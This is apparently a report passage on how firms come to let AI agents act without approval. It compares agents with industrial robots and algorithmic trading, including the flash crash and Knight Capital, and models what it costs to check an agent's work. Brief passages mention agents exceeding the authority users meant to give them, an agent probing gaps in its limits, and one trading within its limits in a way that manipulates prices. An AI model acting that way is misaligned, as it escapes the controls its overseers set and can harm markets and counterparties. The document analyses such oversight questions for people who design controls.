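A worker can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that the most valuable uses of agents require changes in a firm's "architecture", meaning relatively fixed things such as its rules, skills and contracts. He ranks explaining the task and making sure the agent tries to do it as the easiest difficulties. Harder ones are how the agent behaves among other people and agents, whether it gets the information it needs, and whether customers, suppliers and regulators will let it act. Bryan supports the ranking by analogy with tractors and electricity, not with data on agents, but firms in other studies run into several of the same obstacles.

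Information is one of them. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses using Anthropic's models through its programming interface handed over the task, instead of working through it with the model, in 77% of cases. It also concluded that models need the right background for complex tasks, and that some firms may first have to modernise their data. The wholesaler's agent can't tell that an invoice is wrong if the agreed discount exists only in an email to a salesperson who has left. The study covers businesses that already use the models, so it probably understates the problem for those that don't.

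Another is identity. If the wholesaler's agent pays suppliers through the clerk's login, the bank's records will attribute every payment to the clerk, and nobody can withdraw the agent's access without locking the clerk out too. The agent needs its own account, with its own limits and an owner who is responsible for it. Bryan makes the same point about dealings between firms, where a supplier has to know whom an agent represents before accepting its order.

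Job descriptions and procedures also have to change. Bryan gives the example of a company whose technology department reviews all new software as if it were a large purchase from a vendor, which makes little sense when an agent can write a small program for one project and throw it away. Similarly, if an agent drafts the payments that a clerk used to type in, someone has to decide whether the clerk now reviews payments, handles disputes, or does something else.

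When the 2021 Census survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, only about 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or standards. About 43% named cost, 28% trouble finding a use, 12% a lack of expertise and 9% employees' attitudes. These answers cover any use of AI, and managers might worry more about rules if the software could spend money.

### AI-written code at Anthropic

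Software development at Anthropic changed much faster. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing by the company, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic had released Claude Code in February 2025, so most of its engineers' job changed in under two years.

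The 90% figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build or whether to release it. If an engineer reviews every change before it goes live, the agent is still at level 2. A separate Anthropic estimate from September 2026, based on ratings by its own models, comes closer to measuring authority. By that estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

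Several things made the reorganisation quick. Anthropic's code, test results and records of past changes were already in systems that an agent could read, so the company had little data to clean up. Many software teams already had programmers review each other's changes before AI arrived, so an agent could take over the writing while the review step stayed in place. The engineers who used the tool worked for the company that made it, so they could fix a missing connection themselves, while mortgage lenders in 1996 had to wait for Freddie Mac. Code is also easier to check than most work. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was a young firm with few old procedures to abandon, like the new cotton mills that opened with electric motors.

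The ease of checking code can't be the whole explanation, because every company that writes software has that advantage. In the McKinsey survey, only 31% of large companies were expanding their use of coding agents beyond trials. The others may have older systems, stricter security rules or less confidence in the tools. About one respondent in five said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to buy Claude from another company.

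## Industrial robots

Factories let industrial robots swing heavy tools without first comparing them with human workers, because they kept people out of the robots' reach. Mortgage software, by contrast, was allowed to approve loans after its owners had compared it with human underwriters. General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine without anyone approving each lift. In 2018, 57 years later, most American factories still had no robots.

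### From one robot to five million

An industrial robot is an arm that moves along at least three axes and that users can reprogram for different jobs. Tani (1987) collected early robot counts for IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the later counts.

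| Year | Robots in use | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 2,600 | Seven industrial countries |
| 1984 | About 99,000 | The same seven and Belgium |
| 2024 | 4.66 million | Worldwide |
| 2025 | 5 million | Worldwide |

The number grew by about 44% a year in the first of these decades and by roughly 10% a year since. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers but has to estimate how many robots are still running.

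These totals don't show how many factories use robots. For *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*, Leigh, Lee and Kraft surveyed American plants with at least ten employees in late 2018 and found robots in about 27% of those that replied. Only 428 plants did, 5.3% of those invited. The true share could well be lower, because the survey counted driverless carts as robots and plants without robots may have had less reason to answer.

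### Why Japan used more robots

Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, measured how quickly robots spread, using data from 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones. In the United States, it took an average of about 12 years from the first use of robots in an industry for half of the main potential users to begin using them. In Japan it took about 8 years. Robots spread slowly compared with the twelve older innovations in Mansfield's earlier work, which averaged 7.8 years. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, took about 5 years.

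In Mansfield's imitation model, the whole gap between the countries comes from Japan's later start, which let Japanese firms learn from American experience. The two averages aren't quite comparable, since the American one covers ten industries and the Japanese one four.

Once they had started, Japanese firms bought far more robots. In 1985 they used four to eight times as many per 10,000 employees as American firms in the same industry. One reason was that Japanese firms often accepted a return of 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30%. A $100,000 robot that saved $25,000 a year would have met the Japanese threshold but not the American one. Mansfield estimated that American thresholds would have cut Japanese robot use by half or more. A cut of exactly half would still have left Japanese firms with two to four times as many robots per employee as American firms, so other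 causes probably mattered too.

One difference was the work the robots did. In Tani's figures, about 40% of the robots that Japanese makers shipped between 1982 and 1985 were for assembly, mostly of electrical goods and electronics. In Britain and West Germany, about a tenth of robots were for assembly and far more were for welding. Japanese factories had found a second large use for robots, while European factories still used them mainly to weld cars.

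Tani also expressed Japan's lead in years, by fitting a common growth rate of 47% a year to six countries and letting each country's curve start at a different date. Over the period, American factories had a little under a fifth as many robots per worker as Japanese ones. At 47% a year, it would take 4.3 years to grow from the American level to the Japanese one, so Tani put the United States that far behind. The other estimates were 4.9 years for West Germany, 5.8 for Italy, 6.3 for France and 7.5 for Britain. The paper's summary gives the range as 4.4 to 7.8 years, which differs slightly from its regression table.

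These lags were not stable even within the data, though Tani thought they would help to predict how robots would spread. In 1974 the United States had 71% as many robots per worker as Japan, a lag of about a year at the common growth rate. By 1985 it had 14% as many, a lag of about five years. The order of the countries also changed, and by 2025 Germany had more robots per worker than Japan.

The lags also depend on what counts as a robot. Japan's industry association included hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence, but Tani excluded both. Even then, Japan had either 93,000 robots in 1985 or about 65,500, depending on whether simpler programmable machines count. Using the smaller number would have shortened Japan's lead by almost a year.

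### How China's robot density fell by 70%

Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. It allows comparisons between countries of different sizes, but it requires reliable counts of both workers and robots. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, put China's density in 2024 at 567, the third highest in the world. In April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and the Americas* gave 166 for the same year, after China's statistics bureau updated its labour data.

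| For 2024 | First published | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in China | About 2 million | About 2 million |
| Implied manufacturing workers in China | About 36 million | About 122 million |
| Robots per 10,000 workers in China | 567 | 166 |
| China's rank | 3rd | 22nd |
| World average density | 177 | 132 |

The implied numbers of workers are the number of robots divided by robot density. For the whole world, this calculation shows that the revision added about 90 million workers, about 86 million of them in China. Nearly all the fall in the world average therefore came from China's employment figures.

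The first figures put China ahead of Germany and Japan in robot density. The revision left it with barely half the density of the United States, although nothing had changed in its factories. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction and wrote that people would have to reconsider China's standing in robotics on some measures (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). China's density was growing by 17% a year, and at that rate it takes almost eight years to get from the revised figure of 166 to the original 567. The change of denominator therefore moved China back along its own growth curve by more than the longest lag in Tani's table.

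The growth rate of robot density is more reliable than its level, provided statisticians revise every year in the same way. According to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), IFR's newest figures show a density of 193 for China in 2025, up 147% since 2020. But even recent changes can be misleading. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots. If the fall was real and the workforce was constant, the factories must have scrapped about 80,000 of their roughly 390,000 robots, so another revision seems more likely.

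Forecasters of permissions for AI agents face the same problem. About a third of firms with autonomous agents let them make some production changes without review. If a quarter of large companies have such agents, about one in twelve large companies lets agents make such changes.

### How a robot got permission to move

A robot arm that carries a welding gun can kill someone, so letting it move is a serious decision. Factories made this acceptable by keeping people away from the arm. An engineer works out how far the arm can reach and what it might drop or throw, then fences off that space. Opening the gate stops the robot, and someone has to deliberately restart it from outside the fence. If a technician has to be inside to program it, the arm moves slowly, and only while the technician holds down a switch.

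The early robots also had fixed tasks. They replayed a recorded series of positions, so an engineer could watch the whole cycle before allowing it to run. The factory approved the program once rather than every weld, and inspectors checked the finished parts. That is action within set limits, reviewed afterwards (level 3). The robot had no real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because it made no choices that a supervisor might have made differently.

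Written safety standards came decades after General Motors began using robots. The American standard dates from 1986 and the international one, ISO 10218, from 1992. The standards spread a method that factories already had, and gave buyers, installers and inspectors common terms for judging whether an installation was safe.

Fencing off a robot does not protect workers who enter the fenced area. In 1979 a robot arm killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, after he climbed into the storage rack where it was retrieving parts.

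### Robots without fences

Collaborative robots, which went on sale in the late 2000s, are designed to work near people without a full fence. Some slow down or stop when a sensor detects someone nearby. Others limit the force of a collision so that the arm doesn't hurt anyone it bumps into. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published limits on the force and pressure a robot may apply to different parts of the body. Factories can let people work within reach of a force-limited robot if they keep its collisions within those limits.

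A light, slow robot arm can hand screws to an assembler but can't lift a car door at full speed. Even a gentle arm is dangerous if it holds a knife, so engineers assess the whole installation separately for each use. Some end up putting collaborative robots behind barriers anyway.

Collaborative robots made up roughly one in ten industrial robots installed in 2023, about fifteen years after they became available. Leigh and colleagues thought the flexibility and lower price of these robots might lead many more factories to adopt them, but that it was too early to say whether they would overcome the cost barrier. So far, robots allowed to work beside people have added to the market for fenced robots without replacing it.

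### Why they spread slowly

Industrial robots spread slowly after 1961, more likely because each installation needs its own engineering than because permission was lacking. If permission had been the main obstacle, they would have spread quickly from then on. A robot arm arrives without a gripper, a program, or a way of feeding it parts, whereas a numerically controlled machine tool arrives ready to cut metal. That difference may be why the machine tools spread more than twice as fast.

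Suppose a robot arm costs $30,000 and the gripper, fence, programming and testing cost $70,000. Halving the price of the arm cuts the total by only 15%. The other costs add 7 cents to each part if the factory makes a million parts, but $14 if it makes 5,000, so a cheaper arm does little to help a factory with small production runs.

The American survey fits this account. The price of a robot fell from over $130,000 in 1995 to under $30,000 by the late 2010s, yet nearly three-quarters of plants still had none. Plants that made small batches were unlikely to use robots. Among plants with robots, those that had adopted more than ten years earlier averaged 162 employees, and later adopters averaged 48. Plant size stopped predicting adoption once Leigh and colleagues controlled for production volume and other advanced equipment, which suggests that large plants adopted earlier because they produced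 in larger volumes and already knew how to use advanced equipment.

Local expertise seems to matter as well. Plants were about 8 percentage points more likely to have robots for each standard deviation increase in local demand for robot-related skills, as measured by job ads. This could mean that a shortage of engineers limits adoption, or only that areas with more of this demand have more factories suited to robots.

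The survey didn't cover why small-batch plants held back. They may lack capital, or suppliers may prefer customers who order more than one or two robot arms. Wages also played a part. Tani found that wage differences across seven countries in 1984 accounted for about 80% of the variation in robot density, but only with the United States left out, where wages were high and robots few. With it included, the figure was 19%. Neither high wages nor cheap arms would help much where the engineering costs more than the robot saves. IFR now expects easier programming and installation to bring in new kinds of customer.

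### Which agents work behind a fence

A coding agent in a sandbox is the closest match to a caged robot. It can delete every file in its sealed copy without harming the real system, so an engineer can leave it running overnight, just as a foreman can leave a welding cell alone. The risk comes when its work is released. Inspectors know what a good weld looks like, but a software change can be wrong in a way that nobody thought to test. Many teams therefore have a person approve releases, even when the agent needs no approval inside the sandbox.

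The wholesaler can also put limits on its invoice agent that work like the fence around a robot. It can have the bank refuse any payment to an account outside an approved list and any payment that would exceed a weekly total. The bank applies these limits whatever the agent tries to do, as long as the agent can't edit the list. The safety researcher who told her email agent to confirm before acting was relying on the agent to follow that instruction.

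Agents that negotiate with suppliers or answer customers are harder to confine, because their job is to affect people outside the firm. The wholesaler could treat such an agent like a collaborative robot and limit the harm in each contact, for example by capping the discount it may offer. But nobody can measure the harm of a misleading email the way engineers can measure the force of a moving arm.

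Agents also choose their own steps. An engineer can watch a robot's whole cycle in advance, but with an agent can only test the limits on what it can do. Those tests may miss gaps that a welding arm would never find but an agent that writes code might.

Software has a large advantage over robots because a vendor can copy a sandbox built for one programmer to a million others, while each robot needs its own fence and gripper. That could let coding agents avoid the delay that held robots back. The invoice agent falls in between, since banks can offer the same payment limits to every customer, but each wholesaler still has to work out which of its supplier records are correct.

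## Algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading, the use of computer programs to manage trades, is the closest precedent for giving AI agents consequential permissions. Unlike industrial robots, which are fenced off, trading programs spend their owners' money and make trades that bind the other party, and no person approves the individual orders. Algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about half of all trading in American shares a decade later.

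### From the trading floor to electronic markets

In the early 1970s, a broker with an order for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had someone carry it across the floor to the specialist, a dealer who ran the market in that stock. In 1976 the exchange began sending small orders to the specialist's post electronically, but a person still completed the trade.

Electronic routing made it practical to trade a whole basket of shares at once, which became known as program trading. Some firms used it to profit from gaps between the price of the basket and the price of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Other investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that followed a formula to sell more futures as the market fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Portfolio insurance added to the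 selling, though economists disagree about how much. Prices also fell steeply in countries with little program trading.

People placed most of those futures orders by shouting in a trading pit, so having a person in the process didn't prevent the crash. Many investors were following similar formulas and sold because prices were falling. The next morning the NYSE asked its members not to use the electronic system for program trades. In 1988 it adopted a rule to stop all trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day.

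During the 1990s, new electronic markets such as Island matched buyers and sellers by computer, without a dealer. Two rule changes then made trading programs much more useful. In 2001, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. Traders spread their offers over many more prices, so anyone with a large order had to split it into smaller pieces, tedious work that a program could do easily. Regulation NMS, which took effect in 2007, generally stopped markets from trading at a worse price than another market was showing. It protected only prices that a computer could reach immediately, which put exchanges that relied on people to respond at a disadvantage.

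The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from about 80% in 2003 to about a quarter by late 2009. The exchange had automated cautiously, and in 2003 its automatic execution service accepted orders of at most 1,099 shares while specialists still completed most trades by hand.

Investors gave programs two kinds of authority. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares used to hire a floor broker to buy them little by little, so as not to push up the price. Brokers began offering programs that did this, choosing the time, price and size of each small order. A person still decided to buy the 30,000 shares. High-frequency trading firms also let programs decide what to buy and sell, often holding shares for only seconds. In those firms, people approved the strategy and its limits rather than each trade.

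### The automated share of trading

Orders carried no public label showing whether a person or a program had sent them, so every figure for the automated share is an estimate. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) estimated that algorithmic trading grew from near zero about ten years earlier to a third of American volume by 2007. For high-frequency trading alone, The Economist's *Rise of the machines* (2009) put the share at roughly half of NYSE volume, while the Chicago Fed estimated 70% of all American share trading. Skinner (2010), a financial blogger, rejected a 73% estimate from the consultancy Aite Group and preferred Reuters' figure of about 60%.

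| Period | Estimated share | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Near zero | All algorithmic trading, US shares | Hendershott and colleagues |
| 2007 | About a third | All algorithmic trading, US shares | Hendershott and colleagues |
| Mid-2009 | About 50% | High-frequency trading, NYSE | The Economist |
| 2009 | 70% | High-frequency firms, US shares | Chicago Fed |
| 2009 | 73% | High-frequency firms, US shares | Aite Group, disputed by Skinner |
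| 2010 | About 60% | High-speed trading, US shares | Reuters, cited by Skinner |

High-frequency trading is only one part of algorithmic trading, so the total share must have been higher than the last four figures. Programs therefore probably passed half of all volume in 2008 or 2009, about a decade after they became noticeable and more than thirty years after the first electronic orders. In 2007, people in the industry expected programs to reach half by 2010, which was slightly too late. Forecasts for mortgage software had been about two years too early.

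Much of the automated volume was new trading. According to *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, trading in the Dow's shares doubled every 2.9 years in the decade to 2009, which means it grew about elevenfold. If 70% of the final volume came from high-frequency firms, the remaining 30% was more than three times the total volume ten years earlier.

The trading was also concentrated. On one day in October 2008, a single firm traded over 2 billion shares, more than 10% of the American total. Programs' share of trading volume is therefore a poor measure of how many firms had given them this authority.

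### What faster quotes did to trading costs

Trading costs fell as programs spread, but that doesn't show that programs reduced them, because firms may have used programs most in shares that were already cheap to trade. Hendershott and colleagues got around this problem by studying a change at the NYSE in 2003. Until then, clerks typed in the best available buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange replaced this manual entry with "autoquote", software that published each new price at once, which gave trading programs much faster information.

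The exchange switched six large, active stocks to autoquote on 29 January, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. Between those dates, the study could compare stocks that had autoquote with those that didn't on the same day, after allowing for lasting differences between the stocks and for anything that affected the whole market that day. It covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003 and measured the use of programs by the number of electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value traded. Messages in the largest stocks rose by about 50% as the exchange introduced autoquote.

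The main measure of cost was the half-spread, the distance between the price a trader pays and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. The table gives results for the largest fifth of stocks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The averages come from a longer period, 2001 to 2005.

| Measure | Average | Change with autoquote |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted half-spread (published prices) | 5.31 | −0.50 |
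| Effective half-spread (prices traders paid) | 3.67 | −0.17 |

The second change saves a trader 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase, or about 5% of the trading cost. The next two fifths of stocks had slightly larger savings. The study found no reliable effect for the smallest stocks, possibly because most of them switched on the last day, leaving little to compare.

The savings came from quicker price updates. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $20.01 and good news raises its value to $20.10. A faster trader can buy at the old price and take nine cents from the dealer. Dealers who can't watch the news constantly protect themselves by quoting wider spreads, but a program that updates its offer within a fraction of a second needs less protection. In the model Hendershott and colleagues used to explain their results, people leave old prices in place because checking for news costs them too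 much, while a program checks for free.

Programs that supplied these offers also earned more per trade after autoquote, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that competition was weak at first because few firms had good programs. It seems to have grown later. According to Third Way's *The Need For Speed*, the profits of high-speed trading firms fell from $5 billion in 2009 to $1 billion in 2012, though calmer markets may explain part of the drop.

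The study assumes that autoquote affected trading costs only through the use of programs, but human traders also got fresher prices, which may account for some of the benefit. The estimated effect also can't be extrapolated far, because it implies that a typical variation in the use of programs over the five years would have narrowed the quoted half-spread by 5.82 basis points, more than its whole average. The result is best read as good evidence that a modest increase in automation made large stocks a little cheaper to trade. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), has the same main conclusion.

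### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to a single sale. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a popular index future, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a falling market. Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to Stabroek News' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May’s flash crash* (2010).

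The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule works well when high volume means there are many buyers. But fast traders were also buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. As volume rose, the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which at 9% implies total trading of about 30,000 contracts a minute.

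*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade and the accounts involved to examine the traders who normally buy from sellers and pass the contracts on. Together these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The fastest of them traded during the fall much as they had on the previous three days, while the slower ones changed their behaviour. So the high-frequency programs didn't start the crash by malfunctioning, but the firms running them had never been willing to hold enough contracts to stop it.

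Researchers still dispute some details. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund's program only offered contracts and waited for buyers. A later study of the program's orders found that half were for immediate sale.

At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. E-mini prices stabilised when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, many of them involving ordinary investors. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

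The mutual fund company had approved the sale and the selling rule, but it had not set a minimum price. The rule tied the selling speed to trading volume, which other programs could raise. Monitoring would have been difficult because nobody understood the event as it happened. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released their full findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

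The SEC and CFTC's report on the events of May 6, 2010 concluded that a pause in trading can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset (reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010). In June 2010, exchanges had already begun pausing trading in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes.

### Limits before the trade

The SEC was already working on a different risk before the crash. Only brokers can trade directly on an exchange, but many let customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's identity. Some customers had "naked" access, meaning their orders went to the exchange without any check by the broker. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what its customers were doing.

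The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The wholesaler's weekly review of invoices could also let errors build up before anyone notices, though its agent makes far fewer payments.

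The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a credit or capital limit or looks like an error. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. The flash crash strengthened the SEC's case, but smaller trading errors had been happening fairly regularly for years.

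### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of American share trading, had been subject to the rule for just over a year when one of its programs malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in unusual detail.

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated that function, which turned the function back on in the eighth server. Knight had also moved the part that counted completed purchases, so the function kept sending orders to exchanges after a customer's order had been filled.

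That morning 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, and it lost more than $460 million.

Several of Knight's safeguards could have limited the loss if they had been able to stop orders:

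- An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent orders. The final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't display the limits and couldn't block orders.
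- Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its engineers tried to fix the program while it was running and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which turned on the old function there too.

People were watching the program and had information about the error, but they had no quick way to stop it. A rule requiring such controls was in force, and the chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to a $7.5 million error in October 2011, fixing the system responsible without checking whether other systems had similar faults.

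The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight had already lost almost forty times as much, and had merged with a competitor, Getco, by the time of the fine.

The European Union added more specific duties, which took effect in January 2018. Trading firms must test their programs before using them and introduce them under controlled conditions. They must also have a kill switch that immediately cancels all their outstanding orders. Another control, which addresses almost exactly the fault at Knight, disables a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

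### Currencies and corporate bonds

Algorithmic trading came later to currencies and later still to corporate bonds. EBS, one of the two main electronic markets where banks trade currencies with each other, began accepting orders directly from programs in 2003. Automation then spread quickly because a few pairs of currencies account for most of the trading and their prices are always visible. In October 2016, the pound fell sharply within minutes, and the Bank of England thought that pauses in futures trading might have made the fall worse, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. A pause in one market can leave traders in another without the prices they rely on.

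A large company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, with different interest rates and repayment dates. Many of these bonds don't trade on a typical day, so there may be no recent price to check a program's trades against. Investors long bought bonds by phoning dealers, and many electronic systems still ask several dealers for quotes. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved the market for shares in normal conditions and the debt market "to a lesser extent". It also noted studies in which some kinds of program made periods of market stress worse.

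The difference between shares and bonds suggests that the availability of prices mattered more than the quality of the software. The same trading firms and banks had good programmers for both, but only shares had a continuously published price. Bond dealers also profited from customers not knowing the price, so they had less reason to automate.

### Why trading firms could delegate

Four features of share trading made it reasonable for firms to let programs trade without approval. Market prices show within seconds what a position is worth. Firms can cap positions automatically. The firm that makes an error bears most of the loss. A firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses trades to its rivals. The wholesaler's invoice agent shares only some of these features.

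| Condition | Trading shares | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| When a mistake shows | Seconds, if someone compares positions with limits | Days or months, perhaps only when a supplier complains |
| Automatic limits | Caps on orders and total positions | Caps on payments, weekly totals and recipients |
| Undoing a mistake | Sell the shares again, at a loss if the price has moved | Ask for the money back, which fails with a fraudster |
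| Who bears the loss | Mostly the trading firm | Mostly the wholesaler |
| Cost of waiting for approval | The price may be gone | Little, until the invoice is due |

Quick feedback makes a program's work easier to check, but the Knight case shows that the feedback helps only if someone has connected it to a control. Outsiders can also lose money. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

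Pressure from rivals is probably the largest difference between trading and the wholesaler's invoices. The wholesaler loses almost nothing if an invoice due in thirty days waits until Friday for the clerk's approval, so it can keep requiring approval for years. But losses from delay can't be enough on their own to make organisations give AI authority. Attackers exploit slow responses to a security breach, yet few organisations in Darktrace's survey let AI respond on its own. A security team often can't tell quickly whether isolating a device was the right decision, and it has no market price to measure the loss from a mistake.

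Trading firms gave programs authority before regulators wrote rules specifically for programs. American brokers had to install automatic checks in 2011, when programs already handled most share trading, and European rules for trading programs followed in 2018. But general law applied throughout, since brokers were responsible for their trades whether a person or a program placed them. Exchanges and regulators had also changed other rules, such as those on how exchanges publish prices, to make automation possible. A forecast that AI agents will get authority only after a dedicated law would have been wrong for trading programs, although changes to market rules clearly affected when those programs got authority.

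### AI agents in trading

Existing trading programs mostly follow strategies that engineers have specified and tested, while an AI agent can choose its own steps. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers under the SEC, gave generative AI its own section in its annual oversight report for the first time. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), this was also the first of these reports to discuss the risks of AI agents. The risks include agents exceeding the authority users meant to give them, decisions that are hard to trace through many steps, and misuse of sensitive data. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, FINRA suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can access, recording their actions and limiting their behaviour.

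Some brokers are considering agents that design trading strategies and carry out orders with varying amounts of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA has not written new rules for these agents, but it reminded brokers in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its rules are meant to be "technology neutral" and still apply when they use AI. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), interprets FINRA's December report to mean that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act.

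An AI agent that trades shares through a broker will therefore face the same automatic checks as any other program. Brokers could let it trade within limits (level 3) sooner than companies let agents pay suppliers, because the controls already exist and the broker's staff know how to use them. The checks are less useful against an agent that stays within its limits but trades in a way that manipulates prices. To catch that, the broker would have to look for patterns in the agent's orders, and perhaps examine its reasons for placing them.

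## The cost of checking an agent's work

A trading firm can see within seconds what its program's positions are worth, but the wholesaler has to pay a clerk to check its agent's payments. This expense is the agent's verification cost. It affects when a firm can sensibly stop reviewing an agent's actions and how long it needs to learn whether stopping is safe.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, and *c* the cost of checking one action. A check that catches every error saves *pL* on average, so it pays as long as

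*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the wholesaler $2,000 on average and a check takes $15 of the clerk's time. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $20, and the firm should keep checking. If the agent gets 0.5% wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $10, and the firm loses money by checking. The break-even error rate is *c*/*L*, which is 0.75% here.

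The rule also explains why firms set limits by amount. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $15 check is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $3,000. The wholesaler could let the agent pay smaller invoices without a check and send the larger ones to the clerk.

Clerks miss errors too. If a clerk catches a fraction *d* of them, a check saves *dpL* instead of *pL*. The people in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task. A clerk who missed that many wrong payments would save the firm only $12 per check at an error rate of 1%, which is less than the check costs, and the break-even rate would rise to 1.25%. A firm with careless reviewers therefore does better to drop the review sooner, unless it can improve the reviewing. A check that caught 95% of errors would save $19, so the firm could pay up to $4 more for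 it and still break even. People also tend to read requests less carefully after approving many good ones, so the catch rate may fall as the agent improves.

The firm can apply the rule without knowing *d* and *p* separately, because it only needs to count how often the clerk catches an error. If the clerk stops six wrong payments in 1,000, each check saves $12 on average. If the count is low, the firm can plant false invoices to find out whether to drop the review or fix it.

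The rule uses average losses, so a firm that one large mistake could bankrupt should be willing to pay more than *pL* for a check. A firm will count only the losses it has to pay, and the law determines which those are.

### How many clean results are enough

The wholesaler knows what its clerk costs and can estimate what a wrong payment costs, but it can learn the agent's error rate only by checking. Suppose the clerk has checked *n* payments and found no errors. If each payment has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 payments with no errors, the firm can be 95% confident the error rate is below 3%, and after 500, below 0.6%.

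The firm therefore needs about 3*L*/*c* error-free results to show that the error rate is below the break-even rate *c*/*L*, or about 400 for ordinary invoices. The table compares this with two more consequential permissions, using invented but plausible amounts.

| Permission | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Break-even error rate | Clean results needed | Time to collect them |
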